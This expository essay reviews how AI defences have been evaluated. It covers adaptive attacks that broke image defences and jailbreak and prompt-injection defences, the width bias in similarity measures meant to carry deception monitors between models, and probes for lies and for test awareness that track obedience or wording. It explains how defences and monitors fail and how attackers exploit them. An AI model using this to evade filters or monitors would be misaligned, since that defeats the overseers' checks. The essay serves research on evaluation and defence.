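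The thermometer paper's own results showed the second symptom. The paper reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but only 67% against adversarial examples generated on a different network.

The two defences that didn't hide gradients both used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either. The stronger defence, from Madry's group, still classified 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range.

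### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, most researchers started running adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and their attacks weakened every one. Most of the defences added no protection. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the thirteen teams behind the defences, and the twelve that replied all agreed that the attacks worked.

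The table gives examples from the 2018 and 2020 re-tests. The image sets and the permitted changes differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Re-tested | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming the input image | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
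| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Two of these defences, thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All, left adversarially trained networks less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone would have, because the attack used in training was too weak to help much. The k-Winners-Take-All defence was also designed to hide the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues explained why that doesn't work.

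Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand attack, and wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The defence gives each class its own detector, and an attacker has to fool only the detector for the class that the network wrongly picks. The designers tested it with an attack that also raised the other detectors' scores, which wasted much of the change the attack was allowed to make to each input. Targeting one class at a time was enough to cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

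### From images to language

Language models brought two new kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, somebody plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

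One of the defences marks off the text the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request. Attacks from a fixed public test set got past them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. PIGuard, a separate filter, did better than most of the defences but still let through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

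Tests of another defence, MELON, show fairly directly how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute request and checks whether the model takes the same actions. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker had read the MELON paper.

Nasr and colleagues write that the older lessons "seem to have been overlooked" in the move to language models, and judge that testing had become worse than it was for images a decade earlier. Many of the new papers tested their defence only against a fixed list of old attack prompts, and others used a general-purpose automatic attack without adapting it. Even a good automatic attack can miss many weaknesses. In one set of trials, the adaptive search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a public competition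 collectively succeeded in all of them.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight prompt-injection defences more than half the time. *PIArena* (2026), a shared platform for such tests, found that attacks that adjust to the defence's responses did significantly better than fixed ones against nearly every defence.

Some recent defences leave the model unchanged and put ordinary software around it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an automated attacker that learned from its failures made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the surrounding program, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but the task was to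 keep a few secrets, which suits a filter because the defender knows exactly what must not get out. It is harder to say in advance which emails an assistant should never send. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for software that checks an assistant's actions, in which the attacker knows the rules. It warns that "the field is repeating its mistake" if these defences fail as the earlier ones did.

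### Why the lesson did not stick

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation. David Wagner, who helped to refute defensive distillation and co-wrote the 2018 study, also co-wrote Meta SecAlign and StruQ, two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote both StruQ and the paper that broke it.

Strong attacks take a lot of resources, which explains some of the weak testing, especially for language models. One widely used automatic attack needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues' competition had more than 500 participants, which few academic groups could afford. Gradients are also less reliable for text than for images, so researchers had no strong attack that took few resources, and they used lists instead.

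For images, the computation required is a weaker excuse for not testing against strong attacks. The designers of the random-resizing defence called a stronger attack "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then carried it out by sampling. The main attacks in the ensemble-diversity paper ran for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it further, to 10%. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and that all the tools they needed were already well known.

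It probably matters more that researchers test their own defences. They hope the attack will fail, so when it does, they have little reason to check whether it was a good one. The error-correcting-codes paper, for example, reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range, and presented the accuracy curve as "crucial evidence" of real robustness. But changes that large can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, and with ten equally common classes, no classifier can label more than about 10% of those rectangles correctly. The attack must have missed many changes that would have fooled the classifier.

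Reviewers accepted this defence, as they did the other twelve in the 2020 study. They may have lacked training in security, which would explain why they took a failed attack as evidence, but none of the re-evaluations investigated who the reviewers were.

Researchers also applied the lesson mechanically. Tramèr and colleagues often found that researchers had reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten some earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list of five symptoms of hidden gradients might not cover every case. Yet according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), it became common to treat a defence that showed none of the symptoms as cleared.

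### In defence of the defenders

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate an adaptive attack, because for any given attack somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack, the best automatic tool of the time, only partly broke two defences that the team broke completely by hand. A researcher who wants to test a defence properly therefore has no standard test to run, and the result depends on the tester's skill and patience. Fixed tests let people compare defences, which Nasr and colleagues say their own figures do not always allow. *Position* (2025) argues that language models have made testing harder, since it is often unclear what counts as a successful attack.

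A broken defence may still contain a good idea. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't consider the techniques they studied worthless. One of the thirteen defences they tested, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. When they removed that step and attacked the classifier underneath, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, even though it had never trained on adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues likewise accept that filters for language models can be worth having against careless attackers.

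Adversarial training is the best argument for patience with defences that have only been tested against weak attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 version used a one-step attack, and networks trained that way fail quickly against stronger ones. Madry's group later trained networks against a many-step attack, and their defence held up best in 2018. If reviewers in 2014 had insisted that a defence survive the strongest possible attack, they might have rejected the idea before anyone could improve it. They could instead have accepted it and asked for a more modest claim.

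## Measures of similarity between neural networks

Some safety methods examine a network's internals instead of testing its outputs. A developer might train a monitor to raise an alarm when a language model's representations resemble those of a model deceiving someone. Interpretability researchers might spend months working out what one model's internal activity represents. If the developer then releases a new model that represents inputs much as the old one did, the monitor may work again with a little adjustment. Findings from a small model that anyone can inspect may also hold for a large one that few people can, if the two represent inputs similarly. If the new model represents inputs differently, the monitor may raise no alarm even when the model is deceiving someone.

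By the early 1970s, statisticians had a measure of how similar two representations are. By 2009 they had explained why it comes out too high when there are few inputs and many measurements of each. Machine learning researchers adopted the same measure in 2019 under another name. They credited the earlier source of the formula, but some of them went on using it without correcting for this bias.

### One formula with two names

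To compare two networks, researchers run the same *n* inputs through both and record the activity of every neuron in a chosen layer. This gives a table *X* for one network and a table *Y* for the other, each with a row per input and a column per neuron. They *centre* the tables by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. Comparing the tables column by column would be pointless, because the seventh neuron in one network has no particular connection with the seventh in the other.

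Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a measure called linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA):

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ · ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖).

Here *Y*<sup>T</sup>*X* is a table with one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each network. Each entry is the sum of the products of the two neurons' responses, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 0 if no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other, and 1 if one representation is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

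The *RV coefficient*, which Robert and Escoufier set out in 1976, starts from pairs of inputs instead of pairs of neurons. The table *XX*<sup>T</sup> has an entry for every pair of inputs, showing how similar they are within the first network. The RV coefficient compares that table with *YY*<sup>T</sup>:

RV(*X*, *Y*) = tr(*XX*<sup>T</sup>*YY*<sup>T</sup>) / √(tr[(*XX*<sup>T</sup>)²] · tr[(*YY*<sup>T</sup>)²]),

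where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves its trace unchanged. So tr(*XX*<sup>T</sup>*YY*<sup>T</sup>) equals tr(*Y*<sup>T</sup>*XX*<sup>T</sup>*Y*), which is ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖², and the same step turns tr[(*XX*<sup>T</sup>)²] into ‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖². On centred data, the two formulas are identical.

Take two networks with one neuron each, whose responses to three inputs are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Both lists already average zero. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives 1, and multiplying each by itself gives 2, so CKA is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25. For the RV coefficient, the tables of pairs are

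| *XX*<sup>T</sup> | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

and

| *YY*<sup>T</sup> | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the top-left entry is non-zero in both tables, so the products add up to 1. The squared entries of each table add up to 4, so RV is 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25. This equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two neurons, which is 0.5. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, list this equality as a general property of the RV coefficient when each data table has a single column.

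Kornblith and colleagues state that linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is equivalent to the RV coefficient. They cite Robert and Escoufier for the RV coefficient, credit the kernel version to papers from 2002 and 2012, and trace another equivalent measure to a psychologist's 1951 report. The formula therefore gained a new name, but it was neither neglected nor rediscovered in 2019. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) gives both names in a single definition.

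The new part was showing that the measure works on networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one in the same position. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time. The measures then in use, which rely on a technique called canonical correlation analysis, managed 15.1% at best. (The gap was much smaller on transformers, the type of network behind language models, where every measure did reasonably well.)

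Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of neurons that correlate across the two networks, regardless of how much of the activity those sums account for. CKA gives more weight to the patterns that vary most. This weighting is why CKA did better, but it is a drawback when the goal is to reuse a monitor on another network. Suppose each network has one pattern with a variance of 100 and another with a variance of 1, and the networks agree perfectly on the large pattern and not at all on the small one. CKA is then 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999. If the monitor reads the small pattern, this high score is not evidence that it will work on the second network.

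### Comparing pairs of inputs before 2017

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, the best known of the earlier measures, in 2017. According to Kornblith and colleagues, results from Raghu's group and from another group in 2018 suggested that networks trained from different starting weights had little in common in their middle layers. Results with CKA suggested the opposite, because CKA compares how each network relates the inputs to one another.

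Laakso and Cottrell had already used that idea in 2000. They compared small networks by measuring the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs, then correlating one network's distances with the other's. Neuroscientists had a harder version of the same problem, because a neuron in a monkey's brain has no counterpart in a person's. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues named their solution *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). In a common version, the researcher takes 1 minus the correlation between the responses to each pair of pictures, puts the results in a table, and computes a rank correlation between the tables for two brains, or for a brain and a network.

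*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) cites a 2024 result that RSA and CKA are equivalent if RSA includes an extra centring step. Yet neuroscientists mostly use RSA and deep-learning researchers mostly use CKA, as *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) notes.

In April 2019, *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* described RSA as "still unexplored" for comparing deep networks with each other. That may well have been true, but Laakso and Cottrell had done much the same with shallow networks nineteen years earlier. Kornblith and colleagues cite the 2008 work on RSA as well as Laakso and Cottrell. It is unclear whether Raghu's group knew of either in 2017. If they had compared pairs of inputs, the field might not have spent two years believing that similar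 networks learn different things, but that is a guess.

RSA would not have settled every question. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, reports that the method has produced contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons of primate vision with deep networks.

### A score that rises with width

A correlation computed from three data points is worth very little, and the same goes for the RV coefficient. Josse and Holmes give its average value when somebody shuffles the rows of one table, so that each input is paired with the wrong partner:

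average RV = √(β<sub>*x*</sub> β<sub>*y*</sub>) / (*n* − 1).

The number β measures how many independent patterns a table contains. It is 1 if all the columns vary together, and equals the number of columns if they are all uncorrelated and equally variable. In the example above, both values of β are 1 and *n* is 3, so random pairing gives 0.5 on average, and the score of 0.25 is below chance.

Smilde, Kiers and colleagues (2009), in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data*, addressed the problem for biologists, who often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen samples. According to *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations*, the RV coefficient had been high in almost every comparison they made in a study of gene activity. They attributed this to the diagonals of *XX*<sup>T</sup> and *YY*<sup>T</sup>, which compare each input with itself. A diagonal entry is a sum of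 squares, so it grows in proportion to the number of columns. In random data, the other entries are sums of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. With 10,000 columns of unit variance, a diagonal entry is about 10,000 and the others are typically around 100 in magnitude. When there are far more columns than rows, the diagonals dominate both matrices, so the RV coefficient is high even if the datasets are unrelated.

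For two unrelated random tables with *n* rows and *p* columns each, Smilde and colleagues' approximation simplifies to *p*/(*p* + *n* + 1), which gives these scores:

| Inputs | Neurons in each layer | Score for unrelated random data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 512 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.83 |

Real neurons correlate with one another, which lowers β and makes the inflation smaller than this. Smilde and colleagues corrected for the inflation by deleting the diagonal of each table before comparing the two. This lowers the score in the three-input example to 0, because the only entry the tables shared was on the diagonal.

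Other statisticians had found the same bias independently. Josse and Holmes name a 1995 paper by Kazi-Aoual and colleagues and a 2008 paper led by Josse. They also remark that machine learning researchers working on kernel measures of dependence, the family that includes CKA, seemed to have overlooked the RV coefficient altogether. Of the papers that cited the original RV work and had a particular field of application, 40% were in ecology and almost 30% were in food science.

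Kornblith and colleagues closed that gap for the formula but only partly for what was known about its limits. They do not cite Smilde and colleagues, and it is unclear whether they knew of that paper. They did know that a 2007 paper had given an unbiased estimator for the numerator of CKA, but they defined CKA with the usual biased one. In their abstract, they say their measure avoids a limitation of canonical correlation analysis, which can't tell representations apart once there are at least as many neurons as inputs. CKA does avoid this, but a reader could easily conclude that wide layers were no longer a problem. Kornblith and colleagues also report that CKA between networks approaches 1 as their layers get wider. The estimator's bias also raises CKA as layers widen, so this finding in particular needed a comparison with chance.

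In December 2019, Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019) applied the correction to speech-recognition networks in *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*. They cited both Kornblith's and Smilde's groups, warned that the RV coefficient tends to 1 for unrelated data when there are few inputs, and used an existing Python package to compute the version without diagonals. Kornblith's group also added a debiased CKA to an updated version of their own paper.

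Five years later, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) complained in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that uncorrected scores were still appearing. They compared image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that each went with the wrong picture. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI scans and not at all for magnetic recordings (MEG). Debiased CKA correctly gave zero for the shuffled data. On the unshuffled data, it found a small real similarity for the fMRI scans and none for the magnetic recordings. Murphy and colleagues also note that a 2023 project, which had trained networks to match recordings from monkeys' brains by raising their CKA score, did not specify the debiased version. This looks like an unused lesson, since anyone using CKA would have cited the paper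 whose updated version contains the fix.

Neuroscientists have some excuse, because the fix can make similarity scores too low. Kang and colleagues show that recording only a small sample of a brain's neurons makes CKA too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the popular debiased estimator can be arbitrarily small for perfectly matched representations when both inputs and neurons are samples. People who study artificial networks can record every neuron, so this is less of a problem for them.

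### Do models converge on one representation?

Interpretability would be much easier if all good models ended up representing the world in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text. They likened this shared model to Plato's ideal forms.

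Huh and colleagues ran their main test on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each captioned picture, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation and counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

In February 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposed an "Aristotelian" alternative and pointed to two ways a bigger model can score higher without being more similar. One is the width bias. The other comes from depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs that could match by chance, and doubling the depth of both raises that to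 1,152.

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeat the procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. They then use the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled runs exceed as the new zero. A raw score *s* above τ becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), and any lower score becomes 0. For example, if τ is 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

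Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are near each other, but not about the distances between them. They also list the RV coefficient among the measures that lost their upward trend, but this is not separate evidence, because the RV coefficient coincides with linear CKA on centred data, as they note in their appendix.

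Gröger and colleagues cite earlier attempts at correction by Smilde's, Murphy's and Chun's groups, so their work on width extends a known result. It also weakens Huh and colleagues' findings less than the title might suggest. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that Huh's group had found only a "weak trend" with CKA. Huh's group relied on nearest neighbours for that reason.

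Koepke and colleagues question whether the nearest neighbours used in such comparisons are close enough to be meaningful. Among only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models can pick the same one because nothing closer is available. When they searched 15 million items instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make. Some fall was to be expected, because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than ten out of 1,024. Strictness alone can't explain the result, however, since pairs of models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree under the same test. Agreement between pictures and text also held steady when the number of neighbours was kept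 at 1% of the items as the collection grew.

They argue that Gröger's "local" similarity was therefore not very local. Ten items out of 1,024 is about 1%, which is enough to show that both models group cars with cars. This seems right, and it leaves the Aristotelian hypothesis with less support than the calibrated scores suggest. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that, for one simple type of network, the training procedure determines whether distances agree between runs.

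The agreement between models trained on the same kind of data is the more relevant finding for moving a monitor from one language model to another. It is encouraging, but none of these experiments moved a monitor.

### Joining two networks together

*Model stitching* tests whether one trained network can use another's representation, so researchers don't have to choose between comparing distances, correlations or neighbours. They connect the lower layers of network A to the upper layers of network B through a small new layer, usually a linear one, and train only that layer. If the combined network does its task almost as well as B did alone, B's upper layers can evidently use A's representation.

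Lenc and Vedaldi proposed stitching in 2015 and found that the early layers of image classifiers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Kornblith and colleagues do not cite them, and write that they know of no earlier use of linear regression to measure how similar two networks' representations are. Lenc and Vedaldi's work does not strictly contradict this, because a stitching layer is trained to perform the task, while regression is trained to reproduce the other network's activity. But both methods fit a linear map from one network to the other, so Kornblith and colleagues should have discussed the 2015 paper.

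Bansal and colleagues revived stitching in 2021. They credited Lenc and Vedaldi and put "revisiting" in their title, so this was neither neglect nor rediscovery. They found that good networks of the same design could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy even when they had been trained very differently, for instance one on labelled pictures and the other on unlabelled ones. They also argued that stitching could reveal things that CKA could not. In some cases, plugging in lower layers trained on more data improved a weaker network.

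A successful stitch is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Suppose both networks sort handwritten digits, and A's representation forms ten clusters, one for each digit. The new layer only has to move each cluster to a place where B's upper layers give the right answer. This can work even if A has discarded all the information about slant, thickness and style that B's lower layers would have kept. Smith and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by stitching clustered random noise into a trained image classifier. Koepke and colleagues cite this and another 2025 paper as evidence that networks can be compatible in behaviour without sharing internal structure. A deception monitor depends on details that the original task may not have needed, so it has to be tested directly on the new network with examples of deception.

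## Probing and causal tests inside language models

A deception monitor usually contains a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's representations. Language-processing researchers were training probes on language models by 2016, and by 2019 they had shown why a probe's accuracy can mislead. A few years later, safety researchers started using probes to look for truth and lies. Many of them came from a different community, and they did not always use the checks that language-processing researchers had developed.

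### Two communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups came to study the same models. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older group, which came out of natural language processing (NLP). From about 2016, its researchers looked inside language networks to find out what they had learned about grammar. They trained probes, searched for neurons that responded to a particular concept, and traced which earlier words a network used when processing text.

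The newer group started with image classifiers. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term *mechanistic interpretability* in 2020 for work that explains a classifier through its neurons and the connections between them. Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Many researchers had come to distrust those maps. The approach was new within computer vision. In 2021 the researchers around this project, some of whom had moved to the AI company Anthropic, switched to language models, where NLP researchers had been pursuing similar aims for about five years.

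Many of the people who joined them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They thought that language models might endanger humanity and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums and chat servers, which meant that many NLP researchers did not know about their work either. Popular guides for newcomers began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

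Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints about this from social media. In 2023, for instance, the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov objected that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did not engage with about five years of work on its topic. Such posts show that NLP researchers felt overlooked, but they are weaker evidence of how much earlier work the newer group repeated, because people whose work goes uncited are quick to recognise it in other people's papers.

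### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. She takes sentences labeled with each word's part of speech, runs them through the model without changing its weights, and records each word's representation at one layer. She then trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the part of speech from the representation alone, and tests it on new sentences. The simplest probes are linear, like the spam filter that adds up word weights, and others are small neural networks.

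Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, report that three groups, two in NLP and one in computer vision, independently introduced linear probes for the inner layers of deep networks. All three published in 2016, so this was a parallel discovery.

A probe can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing about grammar. The representation of "dog" usually contains enough information to identify the word, so a powerful probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this called a *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No language model could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. A probe's *selectivity*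 is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same probe did almost as well on tags unrelated to ELMo. Shrinking the probe barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made memorising much harder, though even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

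The control task also changed how two of ELMo's layers compared. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. A probe on an untrained network, built on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, was almost as accurate as the one on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

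Other NLP researchers soon criticised the details. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that the random tags are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be described to someone who already has the representations. This measure accounts for the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. By 2020, anyone who looked up probing in the NLP literature would have found both the problem and several ways to deal with it.

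### Probing for truth without labels

Safety researchers want to know whether a model internally represents its answer as false. An ordinary probe needs examples that people have labelled true or false, and people can't reliably label answers to questions they can't answer themselves. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that works without these labels.

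The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's representation of each and subtracts the average for all "Yes" versions or all "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*<sup>+</sup> for "Yes" and *p*<sup>−</sup> for "No". Training minimises

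[*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)².

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The loss is zero when one statement gets 1 and the other gets 0.

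CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% when Burns and colleagues asked the models directly. A probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues cite neither Hewitt and Liang nor any of the three 2016 papers that introduced probes, and their main experiments include no random-label control. It is unclear whether they knew of the earlier debate, but one of them, Dan Klein, is a long-standing NLP researcher, so it would be surprising if nobody in the group had heard of it. If they did know, they did not apply its lesson. The missing control is partly excusable, because CCS trains without labels and so has none to randomise. In other checks, a probe trained on one set of questions usually worked on the others, and CCS's accuracy held up when a preamble full of wrong answers cut one model's own accuracy by 9.5 points.

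Their case depended on the idea that few features other than truth would satisfy the two conditions. A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and give "No" the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may not be able to count letters, and training may not find a probe that does.

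Experiments showed that the problem was real. Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and in many runs it separated the bananas from the sheds perfectly. When the prompt instead included a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive", the probe tracked Alice's opinion. (With a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat herself emphatically to get such a clear result.)

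The banana experiment resembles a control task, since it attaches a random label to each example and checks whether the probe learns it. But the model could read the words "Banana" and "Shed", so the probe had nothing to memorise. It picked the most prominent of several features in the representation. Familiarity with control tasks might have led Burns and colleagues to try something similar in 2022, though this is a guess. Training CCS is also unreliable. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports training it from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, and it did not consistently find a good solution on all of them.

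### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers built many more probes for lying and deception after CCS. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one of three tests. In each test, true answers lacked a property that usually accompanies truth. In one, the model was told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer came in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so only the false answer followed the instruction.

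The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false answer higher scores 0. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on the obedience test. The other probe scored 0.96 on that test but 0 on another. The probe by Zou's group, whose paper Belinkov had complained about, scored 0.07 on the obedience test. Most of the probes had evidently learned to detect obedience at least as much as truth.

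Hewitt and Liang's random-label test would probably not have exposed this fault. The test catches probes that memorise, whereas these probes read a real property of the model that was given the wrong name. All eight are linear, and a linear probe that reads obedience from the representation could still do badly on random labels, which would make its selectivity look excellent. So the results do not show that the designers skipped the older controls, or that those controls would have prevented the error.

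*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains how a probe meant to detect the truth can detect the expected answer instead. In a simple game, a model should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. Jayabahu tested this on a model that had learned to lie to every rival. The probe trained on allies scored 0.006 with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with about twice as many examples, scored 1.000. The truth was therefore still readable from the model, although the first probe's score alone might suggest that the model had hidden or discarded it.

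Other probes are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually compare the model's average representation of prompts that announce a test with that of prompts that look like ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the tasks the same and tried 36 combinations of wording on four models of different sizes. Apparent awareness of being tested rose with model size for 21 combinations and fell for 15. Two published studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models are more aware, and Noël could reproduce both trends by changing the wording.

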